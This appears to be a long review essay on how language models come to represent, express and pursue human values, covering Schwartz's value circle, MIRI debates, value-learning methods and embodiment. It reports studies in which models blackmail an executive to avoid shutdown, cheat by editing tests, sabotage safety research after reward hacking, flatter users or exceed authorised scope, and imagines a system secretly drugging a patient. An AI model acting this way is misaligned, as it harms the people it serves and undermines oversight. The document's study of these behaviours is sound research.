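A language model may reproduce Schwartz's circle of values because human motives really have that structure. People who love novelty would then tend to care less about tradition, and a model would learn this from their letters, novels and arguments. Alternatively, the circle may come from the meanings of words. "Helping friends" and "helping everyone" are similar phrases, so anyone who knows English can guess that people will answer questions about them similarly. Or the model may have learned the circle from text about Schwartz's theory, which dates from 1992. The training text of any large model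 very probably includes his diagrams and questionnaires, as well as many papers that explain which values are opposites.

These explanations can all be partly true. Fischer and colleagues took the idea about word meanings seriously because the bare names of values worked about as well as whole sentences in their experiment. They suggest that values might be understood through which words tend to occur together. But Khamassi and colleagues found that "unfair" was the second-closest word to "fairness" in an OpenAI embedding model, ahead of "justice", and that "disgrace" and "arrogance" were among the nearest neighbours of "dignity". Words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts, so closeness between words is not the same as compatibility between values. The simplest version of the idea, in which only word co-occurrence matters, therefore can't explain how a model puts conflicting values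 on opposite sides.

Testing base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, would help narrow down where the circle comes from. If it appeared only after post-training, the developers' examples and ratings would be the likely source. If base models had it too, all three explanations would remain possible, because the text used in pretraining also includes Schwartz's work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues included base models but compared the models' overall positions rather than the relations between values. Rozen and colleagues recommend that future work compare stages of training.

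Renaming the values would test how much a model depends on remembering the theory. Researchers could replace "benevolence" with an invented word, explain it through new examples, and write new questions that share no phrases with the published ones. If the circular arrangement of values disappeared, the model had probably relied on familiar wording. Existing studies only partly avoid familiar material. Rozen and colleagues took their value anchors from a different questionnaire, but the anchors still came from research on Schwartz's theory, and the questions that followed were his. Han and colleagues used ordinary conversations, but the labels for them used Schwartz's categories.

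An easier test would check whether models reproduce the ways people depart from the theory. People's survey answers never match the theoretical circle exactly. A model that has memorised the circle should match it more closely than it matches the survey data, while a model that has learned from how people write should reproduce at least some of the departures. Rozen and colleagues and Yehudai and colleagues compared their models with human data, and Han and colleagues used the theoretical circle. None of them reports whether the same model matched the human data or the circle more closely.

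The cleanest way to rule out recall of Schwartz's work is to train a model only on text from before 1992. Researchers have already built small models from nineteenth-century and early twentieth-century writing. If a model trained on nothing later than 1913 produced the circle from new questions, it could not have learned it from Schwartz. However, such a model may be too weak to answer a questionnaire consistently, and none of the studies described here used one.

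Even this would not separate human motives from word meanings, because people answering surveys might also give similar answers to similar sentences. In 2014 Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues used language software to predict, from the wording of the questions alone, how answers to questionnaires about leadership and motivation at work would correlate. The software accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in the pattern of answers. It failed on a personality test, so wording doesn't explain everything, and values surveys might resemble either the workplace questionnaires or the personality test.

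Testing whether a model has learned about people's motives or only about the meanings of words requires cases where the two lead to different predictions. For example, people who value tradition might also prefer a certain kind of holiday, even though its description doesn't mention custom or religion. A model that predicts this preference has learned something about people as well as about words. The results on charity and everyday habits suggest that models can make such predictions, but many of those questions are close in meaning to the values themselves. Evidence about what people do when they have to give something up would be better, since agreeing with two similar statements requires no sacrifice.

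Even if Schwartz's circle of values does come from human motives, it doesn't show that those motives are drives. Some of the conflicts between values could arise for any agent that has limited time and can only be in one place. For example, a monk can't keep a vow of silence and present a radio programme, whatever made him want to do either. The circle would look the same if people had an innate desire for pleasure but learned to value tradition entirely from their elders. It shows which values the same people tend to hold, and a model can learn that from text without having any of the needs that Schwartz thinks helped to produce those values.

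## Whether a model that knows human values also pursues them

A model can know which values people tend to hold together without acting on any of them. A con man who courts lonely widows, for example, knows a great deal about trust and loyalty because he makes his living by predicting how trusting people behave. When people say that a model "has values", they may mean that it knows about those values, that it expresses support for them, or that it acts on them.

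### Representing, expressing and pursuing

A model represents a value if some pattern of its internal activity tracks that value. Probes have detected such patterns for curiosity and several other values. A model expresses a value if its answers state or display it. It pursues a value if the value guides its actions, even when acting differently would be easier or earn a higher score.

An estate agent might use a model to advertise a flat with damp behind a wardrobe, and write in the notes that buyers needn't hear about it. The model represents honesty if its internal pattern for honesty responds to this remark. It expresses honesty if the agent asks whether sellers should disclose defects and it answers yes. It pursues honesty only if it refuses to write an advertisement that hides the damp. One refusal wouldn't establish much, since the model might have learned only a rule about property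 advertisements. We would want to see the same honesty in letters, contracts and accounts, including when the agent would clearly prefer a lie.

Here, a model pursues human values if it acts on them. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that really valuing something also requires a body that can be harmed, but a model could act on human values without one.

### What each stage of training contributes

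Pretraining mainly produces representations. A model predicts a quarrel in a novel better if it can tell which character feels betrayed. It also learns to express almost any value, because it has to convincingly continue text written by pacifists, generals and swindlers.

Post-training narrows this range. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If they are right, developers who reward patient, honest answers make the model more likely to write as a patient, honest character it has already learned to simulate. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Heylighen explains why developers don't rely on feedback alone. People could never rate enough answers to teach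 a model everything it needs to know, so most of its knowledge has to come from predicting text.

Post-training affects the values a model expresses differently from the values it pursues. When people compare two answers in a chat, they judge what the model wrote, so their ratings mostly shape what it expresses. Developers also train models as agents that use tools and carry out long tasks, and the reward then often depends on whether the result passes a check. If the task is to repair a program, a model that secretly edits the tests may receive the same reward as one that fixes the bug. Developers can therefore train a model to praise honesty in conversation while unintentionally rewarding it for cheating on tasks.

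### The dispute over GPT-4's moral knowledge

Before language models became capable, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, often described how hard it would be to tell a machine what people want. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing for their mother, who is trapped in a burning building, to be further from its centre. A genie could grant the wish by throwing her out of the building, because the wish didn't specify that she should stay alive and healthy. Yudkowsky thought that a complete wish would have to cover all the judgements the person making it would make.

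GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, usually handled such requests sensibly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues should therefore think alignment is easier than they had believed. He distinguished understanding values from specifying them. A system that understands values might still lie about them or say nothing, whereas specifying them requires a function that openly reports how good any outcome is. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to providing one, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's.

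He claimed that MIRI had expected two hard problems, specifying values and getting a system to pursue them, and that the first was turning out to be easier. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI systems to misunderstand them. He cited a 2016 paper in which Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and his first explanation for the flood was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

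Yudkowsky replied that his essay was about how much complexity has to end up inside the AI. He thought alignment would still be too hard even with a perfect device for judging outcomes, because nobody knows how to make an AI aim at anything in particular. Soares recalled that people had expected an AI to work out what humans value by reading Wikipedia and watching some of them, and had thought the hard part was making it care. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda supports his recollection. It points out that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable do not start to find contraceptives abhorrent. A machine could likewise work out what its designers intended without adopting their aims.

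Barnett answered that the difficulty of making a system care about human values does not show how hard it was to specify them. He seems to be right about the history, since MIRI's writings treat both problems as serious. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues has also acknowledged that neither of them expected such good language abilities so early.

The more important disagreement is about how much an accurate judge of outcomes helps in building a system that pursues good ones. Barnett thinks it helps because the AI would only have to care about the output of an existing function, which is a simpler target than everything people value. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives another reason for optimism: models need to understand human concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early, which makes their motivations more likely to form around those concepts. Natural selection could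 not shape human motivations around the concept of inclusive fitness in this way, because early humans had no such concept. This difference weakens MIRI's comparison with contraceptives, though it doesn't make human-like motives certain.

Barnett's proposed function also has a practical limitation, because it judges descriptions and so depends on what they mention. If a plan for rescuing the mother doesn't say that the ladder will block the neighbours' only exit, a sensible judge will approve it. Pictures would help, but someone, possibly the AI system itself, still has to decide what to show the judge.

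### Concepts, steering and robustness

Millidge, who was optimistic about AI training because he thinks human values are mostly learned concepts, divided alignment into three problems. A system's concepts of human values must be close to the real values. Training must make the system pursue what those concepts describe. And the system must keep pursuing it under pressure from inside and outside.

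Millidge thought the problem of concepts was probably the easiest and would mostly disappear as models improved. GPT-4's moral knowledge is evidence for this. He was least sure about steering. Training on human ratings evidently steered models to some extent, but he didn't know how much, or whether it used moral concepts the models already had or built new ones.

The need for robustness explains why a judge as good as an average person may not be good enough. A system that searches for the best plan relies on estimates, and each estimate contains some error:

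estimated value = true value + error

Suppose that all available plans are equally good, and that the errors in the system's estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. The system picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error in its favour. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans will seem about 1.5 points better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.2 points better. Real plans differ in quality, so searching also finds better ones, but a wider search gives the system more chances to find a plan it badly misjudges. A model might answer everyday moral questions very well and still make serious mistakes when it chooses among millions of unusual plans.

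Users also put pressure on models by writing prompts designed to get around their training. Millidge worried that someone could change a system's values by presenting it with compelling philosophy.

### Whether kindness depends on human history

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training will make a model kind, however well it understands kindness. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that human kindness depends on particular features of how our brains and societies developed.

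Their main example is the wince people feel when they see someone drop a rock on his toe. They guess that our ancestors needed to predict one another to tell friends from traitors. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor could use its own similar brain as a template. Imagining another person's feelings was not fully separate from having feelings of one's own, so one person's pain could hurt another. Friendship, romantic love and family love later blurred into a more general goodwill. An AI system has no human body and doesn't start with a brain like ours, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself, and it can learn that a stubbed toe hurts them without having any reaction like a wince.

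Yudkowsky and Soares think culture mattered as well. Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal standing, played an important role in ending most slavery. They would like to think people could have ended it without such specific beliefs, but they say that isn't what happened. They add that we can't simply raise an AI like a child, because the effects of a human upbringing depend on having a human brain. They would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think kindness is even less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI.

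They acknowledge that their account of the wince is a guess, and we can't tell from a single history how many other routes to universal concern exist. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, who freed themselves by revolt in the 1790s, hardly needed missionaries to tell them that slavery was wrong, although people can want freedom for themselves without wanting it for everyone.

The bigger weakness is that the argument explains how kindness first evolved, but a language model doesn't have to evolve it again because it learns from the writing of people who are already kind. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to robot arms, which work without the blood that human arms need, to show that an AI could be highly capable without human feelings. By the same reasoning, an AI might be reliably considerate without the mechanism that makes humans wince. Their argument is therefore much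 weaker against the view that kindness can come from training on human examples than against the view that it follows automatically from intelligence. We have to look at how trained models behave to find out whether such training produces kindness.

### Values in conversations and everyday dilemmas

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the values a model expresses. The researchers took a random sample of 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude models during one week in February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which the answer required judgement and not just facts. To protect users' privacy, they had a Claude model read these conversations and list the values in them. For example, if a user complained about his role at work and Claude suggested ways to reshape it, the list might include "personal agency".

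The list for Claude contained 3,307 different values. The most common ones suited an assistant. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 percent of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9 percent and transparency in 17.4 percent. Many others depended on the subject. Claude tended to express "healthy boundaries" when people asked about relationships and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events.

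Claude supported the user's values in 42.7 percent of conversations and resisted them in 5.4 percent. It strongly resisted them in 3.0 percent, mostly when users expressed values such as rule-breaking or moral nihilism, often while asking for something harmful. In about 20 percent of supportive exchanges, Claude repeated a value the user had expressed. Huang and colleagues note that this could be appropriate responsiveness or flattery.

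These results are good evidence of which values a model expresses but weaker evidence of which it pursues, because Huang and colleagues count as a value any consideration that appears to influence an answer. A model that adopted each user's outlook in turn would also express thousands of values. The refusals are better evidence of pursuit, since declining to help with hacking is a small action as well as a statement, and it goes against what the user wants. But nearly all the conversations involved models that are now old, and a Claude model both wrote the answers and identified the values in them. Human reviewers agreed with its labels 98.8 percent of the time, which makes gross errors unlikely but doesn't rule out that the reviewers and the model both tend to see too much helpfulness.

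Choices between conflicting values come a little closer to conduct. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, collected 5,728 dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these values into four: growth, achievement, security and connection with others. They then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash pick one option in each dilemma, and calculated how often each value won:

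winning rate of growth over security = times the model picked growth ÷ dilemmas between growth and security

The researchers averaged each value's win rates against the other three. Connection came last in all three models, and growth beat both connection and security. When they reversed the order of the options, about 92.5 percent of the choices stayed the same, so the models weren't just picking the first option.

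This result contrasts with those from questionnaires, on which models tend to rank benevolence near the top, as people do. But the two kinds of study used different models and categories, and Chen and colleagues never asked the models to state their values. The dilemmas may also explain part of the result. People who ask strangers whether to give up a friendship often describe a friend who treats them badly, so a model's advice to leave may reflect a judgment about that friend rather than a low value placed on connection. To show that the models undervalue connection, Chen and colleagues would need to compare the models' answers with people's answers to the same questions.

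### When words and actions differ

A direct test compares what a model says it values with what it chooses. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra asked models to imagine themselves in various countries and situations and say how far they agreed with each of 56 values. The models then chose between an action that fitted the value and one that went against it. Their choices often did not match their statements, and the size of the mismatch varied between models and situations. However, the actions were only written descriptions, so the study compares two kinds of answer rather than answers with behaviour.

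In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models, one at a time, control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. Some models noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

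These models knew that blackmail was wrong, so a lack of moral knowledge doesn't explain what they did. However, the researchers had arranged the story so that blackmail was almost the only way to avoid the shutdown, and a model trained on many thrillers might continue the plot in the obvious way. Some evidence against this explanation is that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of runs when it wrote that it believed the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. But what a model writes about its beliefs doesn't always show what drives its behaviour.

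In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). That result does not show why the model exceeded its scope.

### Training on insecure code

A 2025 experiment gives better evidence about causes because the researchers changed one thing about the training and observed the effects. For *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics or politics. Afterwards, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised tyrants or gave dangerous advice. On a selected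 set of open questions, it gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did.

The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user said he needed it for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile. So the first model became hostile because the assistant in its training examples was deceiving someone who trusted it, not because of the code itself.

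Later work supports an explanation in terms of characters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal pattern that is especially active when a model reads the words of morally dubious characters. Training on bad answers made it more active. Strengthening the pattern in an ordinary model produced hostile answers, and weakening it in a model trained on bad answers reduced them. Further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

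Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then reported a similar effect in more realistic training, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage research on AI safety. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but much less of its bad behaviour spread beyond the cheating. An actor who plays a thief doesn't usually start stealing, and a model with permission to cheat may be similar.

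These studies partly answer Millidge's question about whether training uses moral concepts a model already has. The bad behaviour spread from code to politics and personal advice, which have nothing in common except that the same sort of character would behave badly in all of them. It is encouraging that rewarding honesty in a few areas might spread good conduct in the same way, but this spread also makes small mistakes in training more dangerous. After training on 6,000 examples of bad code, GPT-4o presumably knew as much about human values as before, yet it pursued them less reliably. Even on the selected questions, though, most of its answers were not hostile.

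### Whether valuing requires a body

Some researchers think that none of this behaviour, good or bad, amounts to valuing. Heylighen argues that values began with living things, which have to keep rebuilding themselves or die. A bacterium that senses less food ahead changes direction. An animal's sense of taste stands in for natural selection by making the animal spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks that human values come from many layers of such mechanisms, with feelings, beliefs and social norms among the latest.

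A language model has nothing comparable at stake. If the power fails, it stops and does nothing to restore it. Heylighen therefore says that models have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". They learn human values from text and training and can apply them well, but these preferences lack the persistence and force of a living body's own. He finds this reassuring because he thinks the desire to dominate comes from competition for resources, which models never went through. He thinks the real danger is that models please their users too readily, even when a user is deluded or suicidal.

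The blackmail experiments are a problem for this reassurance. A model with no drive to survive can still act to avoid a shutdown, perhaps because it was trained on many stories about people and machines that try to survive. Heylighen could reply that the researchers set up the situation that led to the threat. But users will also put models in difficult situations, and a threatening email is just as dangerous to the executive who receives it if the preference behind it was learned rather than innate.

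In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with soft bodies that can tear and sensors that register the damage. Such a robot would have to keep itself within safe limits, as an animal does. Events would then be good or bad for the robot itself, and they suggested that this could give it something like feelings. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh, Damasio and colleagues made a similar argument about language models, which can describe hunger without ever having needed food. They suggested that safety might come from people and machines being sensitive to each other's bodily needs.

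Giving a machine something of its own to lose would not make it care about anyone else. Kadambi and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which simulated agents helped one another only when the researchers linked their internal states, so that one agent's need affected the other. Without such a link, a vulnerable machine might protect only itself, and Heylighen's account of natural selection gives reasons to expect that. Another argument for the importance of bodies is that a machine's goals are imposed by its designers. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, says that even AI systems with robot bodies act "without genuine concern" for this reason. But people don't choose their thirst or their childhood either, so a value can be real even if it came from outside.

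Representations of emotions can affect a language model's behavior even though it has no body. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as fear and calm. Related emotions had similar patterns, and the main differences between patterns roughly matched how pleasant and how intense the emotions are. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed the model's preferences and how often it flattered users, cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail in a test. Blackmail became more common when the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation and rarer when they strengthened the one for calm. The researchers call these states functional emotions and don't claim that the model feels anything.

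In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) accepts that these patterns influence behaviour but thinks they don't amount to a character. She argues that character also requires a body whose regulation gives the system a stake, a continuous history in which emotional episodes accumulate, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. Her point about history matters for conduct, because a person who lies to a friend has to face her later, while a model that starts each conversation afresh does not. But a system could keep a record of its promises and past behaviour without having a body, so this point doesn't show that character requires one.

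Having a body that can be harmed can make a person's values last, as when a man who once nearly drowned teaches children to swim for forty years. But hunger and fear can also weaken those values or keep people from acting on them. The men in Keys's starvation experiment lost interest in their friends, and many witnesses to a crime keep quiet because they are afraid. A model that can't starve lacks a bodily reason to keep its values or to abandon them. It can evidently pick up some of the temptation to act badly from text, though, since an internal pattern representing desperation made blackmail more likely in a model that had nothing to lose.

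Heylighen's claim that acquired preferences do not persist is the testable part of his argument. The insecure-code experiments fit this claim, because a little training changed GPT-4o's behaviour in many areas. However, nobody has shown that a machine with a vulnerable body would have resisted the same training. Armies have often trained gentle young men to kill, even though those men had bodies and a great deal to lose. Conduct depends on whether a value survives new situations, pressure and further training, and having a body at risk is only one possible way to make it survive them.

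Whether a model values anything depends partly on how we define valuing. If a value is a lasting, general standard for judging actions, a sufficiently stable model could have values without a body. If valuing requires that things can go well or badly for the one who values, Heylighen is probably right that current models don't do it. The answer matters for whether we owe the model anything, and it may matter to someone who talks to one every evening and wonders whether it cares about him. But if a model detects that a patient has been prescribed the wrong dose, she benefits whether or not it values anything.

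## Methods of value learning and what each assumes about drives

Suppose a woman in a hospice has a painkiller that works well but makes her drowsy. When visitors are due, she has to choose between pain relief and a clear head, and she declines the drug 73 percent of the time. Her nurses use an AI system that tries to learn what matters to her. It could study her choices, ask for her reasons, or start from what biologists know about pain and attachment. Each method assumes something about how her values relate to her drives, though designers seldom state the assumption.

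### Learning from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning turns ordinary reinforcement learning around. The program receives a record of what someone did and looks for rewards that would explain it. Some versions assume that people always choose what they value most, but most allow for random mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual model, in which an option's probability rises exponentially with its value to the chooser. With two options, it becomes:

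probability that she declines = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × d))

Here d is how much more she values lucidity than relief, and b is how closely her choices follow her values. If b is 0, she chooses at random, and if b is large, she nearly always takes the option she values more. The program has to infer both b and d from the 73 percent, but many pairs fit it equally well.

| b | d | Probability that she declines | What it would mean |
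|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | She values lucidity more and usually chooses accordingly |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.73 | She values lucidity far more but chooses carelessly |
| −1 | −1 | 0.73 | She values relief more but tends to choose against her own values |

The probability depends only on the product of b and d, so a thousand more choices of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of that product but wouldn't determine b or d separately. Programmers usually assume that b is positive, which rules out the last row without any evidence.

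People sometimes choose against what they want. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A program that assumed a positive b would infer that they prefer two treats to five.

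Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases. They prove that any reward function can produce any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Their proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't reveal which values are hers.

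Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing the signs of the reward function and the planner turns an explanation into its opposite and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Some absurd explanations are even shorter. In one, the patient values nothing and carries out a fixed list of actions. In another, she is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does.

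They also argue, though they can't prove it, that the sensible explanation is longer than these because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Yet people routinely judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is possible because people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what counts as a reasonable desire or choice. For example, we assume that the patient doesn't want to scald herself. She handles her kettle carefully, so b must be positive when she makes tea. If b is the same in all her choices, she does value lucidity more. But b might differ between choices, since she could be careful with her kettle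 and still refuse painkillers only because her mother despised people who took them.

Looking inside the chooser could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to please him by losing and think his cards are better. If Alice were a computer program, we could read which of these calculations it performed, as long as the labels in its code were accurate. For a human Alice, we would need to know which brain activity represents wanting something. A tested theory of drives, such as a confirmed version of Byrnes's, could supply part of that knowledge.

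Inverse reinforcement learning makes no assumption about drives, so it can represent a hunger striker's demand as easily as thirst. But it can't distinguish a value from a craving, a habit or a fear, because all of them influence choices. Confusing them could be dangerous in a system that acts on what it infers. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system trying to satisfy an irrational person's preferences can do better by taking control away from that person. For example, if a system inferred that a patient refusing a drug really wanted relief, it might secretly put the drug in her tea.

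### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

When developers train a language model on human ratings, the second model that predicts the raters' choices uses almost the same formula:

probability of picking A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If answer A scores 1 point higher than B, the formula predicts that raters will pick A 73 percent of the time. It treats any consistent pattern in the ratings as a sign of quality, so if raters consistently prefer flattery, flattering answers will score higher.

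Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the dominant approach itself, not only to the errors in such data. They call it preferentist because it treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values and satisfying preferences as the aim of alignment. In their view, people construct preferences from values and reasons, so a record of preferences leaves out what produced them. A second patient might also decline the drug 73 percent of the time, but because she fears addiction. Their choices would look the same until a visit was cancelled, when the first patient would gladly take the drug and the second would still refuse.

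They also doubt that one number can always represent how much more a person values one thing than another. The patient may have no set amount of pain she would accept for an hour with her daughter, in which case d has no definite value. Her choices might then vary because she weighs the two anew each time, and the program would wrongly count that variation as carelessness.

A defender of preferences could reply that declining the drug before a visit and declining it on an empty afternoon are different choices, and that with enough choices, described in enough detail, the two patients' preferences would differ as much as their values do. This works in principle, but no system will see most of those choices, and it can predict them from a reason the patient states in a single conversation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad review that doesn't try to settle any one thesis.

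Preferences also keep changing after developers collect the ratings, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out. For example, a patient who wanted to be lucid in March may want only rest in May.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, and have everyone affected negotiate those standards. In the hospice, the system would follow the standards of a good nursing assistant, which might include explaining the drug's effects, asking about her plans for the day and respecting a refusal. It could do this without knowing whether her refusal comes from love or pride. But the people negotiating the standards still have to decide how much pain matters compared with company, so they need some view of what patients value and need.

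A recent review suggests that most researchers have not addressed these questions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) hand-annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a substitute. They started from four highly cited papers that helped to establish training on human feedback, so the emphasis on preferences may partly reflect that choice. The choice does not explain the lack of definitions as easily. A separate review of 172 papers, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), similarly found that definitions of value alignment are varied and often shallow, and that some papers give none.

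Ahmed and colleagues also worry that developers are replacing human raters with synthetic data and with models that judge other models, which could leave people with fewer ways to contest the values a model learns.

### Written principles and stated reasons

In one method, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A language model compares answers by these principles, and developers use its judgements to train another model. The method's information about people comes mostly from the principles and from what the judging model has learned from text about words like "supportive". It should work best if human values are mostly learned concepts, as Millidge thinks, because people can put concepts into words. It will miss whatever people want but rarely write down.

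Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that the principles in an AI's constitution are often too vague to guide it. They gave Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, a conversation with a parent whose son hated taking Ritalin, and asked it to choose the most relevant principle from its constitution at each turn. When the parent felt overwhelmed, it chose one about supporting "life, liberty, and personal security", which gives a model little guidance on what to say. This criticism applies less to the much longer constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which explains the reasons behind many of its instructions.

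Klingefjord and colleagues proposed interviewing people about their reasons. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. When picking a restaurant to meet an old friend, you might look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Being open matters only because you want to eat there, but the intimacy reflects something you care about in friendship.

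They tested the method on 500 people, chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked the participant what a good answer should take into account. If the participant replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had focused on. It summarised the answers on a card, which the participant could edit. About 97 percent of participants ended up with a card.

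GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, has 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. If one participant judges value A wiser than value B, and another judges value C wiser than A, the first judgment also raises C's score.

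Some evidence suggests that this ranking can find expertise. Women who had considered an abortion most often expressed a value called "informed autonomy". As the researchers added votes, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This evidence covers only one value on one question.

About 89 percent of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89 percent thought their value had ended up in a fair position. These figures are good evidence that people accept the process, but weaker evidence that the cards describe what people value, because a flattering summary might also win approval. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect persuasive writing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk of bias. They had not yet tested how a model trained on the graph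 would behave.

A card for the hospice patient might mention "moments when I can follow what my granddaughter is telling me". That would help a nurse much more than the 73 percent, because it suggests offering the drug as soon as the granddaughter leaves. This method treats the reasons a person endorses as her values, whatever drives lie behind them. The method is compatible with the origin claim, but it fails if her reasons are only a story she tells about drives she can't observe. It is also likely to miss needs that nobody thinks to mention.

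### Starting from a biological prior

A system that learns about a person from a few choices or conversations needs to start with a prior, an assumption about what people are likely to value. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest basing this prior on what humans share with other mammals. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. The system would begin with something like Panksepp's emotional systems, then refine its assumptions by observing people and analysing their books and films.

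They argue that a more accurate prior would let the system learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. In one of their examples, a household robot works out that the family cat is nutritious and cooks it. A robot that began by assuming that mammals form attachments would have a reason to ask the family before cooking the cat.

Sarma and Hay state that mammalian values are not the same as human values, but they treat much of what people call values as derived from mammalian values, cognition and history. They hope that a very capable system might find agreement beneath cultural conflicts. If one friend wants Indian food and another wants Italian, the first may want spice and the second noodles, and both will be happy with Thai. Some conflicts can't be resolved this way. The pacifist and the volunteer in the first section both want their neighbours' approval, but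 knowing that doesn't reveal a policy on military service that would satisfy both.

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested the broader idea that the right starting point makes learning values safer. Simulated agents had to learn how people judged 50 actions described in words. In each of 1,000 rounds, an agent chose one of ten randomly selected actions and received a reward based on how people had rated it. The agents differed in which actions they treated as similar. For example, an agent that steals candy and receives a low reward can avoid other thefts without trying each one if it treats them as similar.

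Agents whose similarity judgements were closer to people's learned faster and chose fewer actions that people considered bad. This supports Sarma and Hay's argument that the starting point matters. But the starting point need not be biological, since many of the similarity judgements in the experiment came from language models, which had learned them from text.

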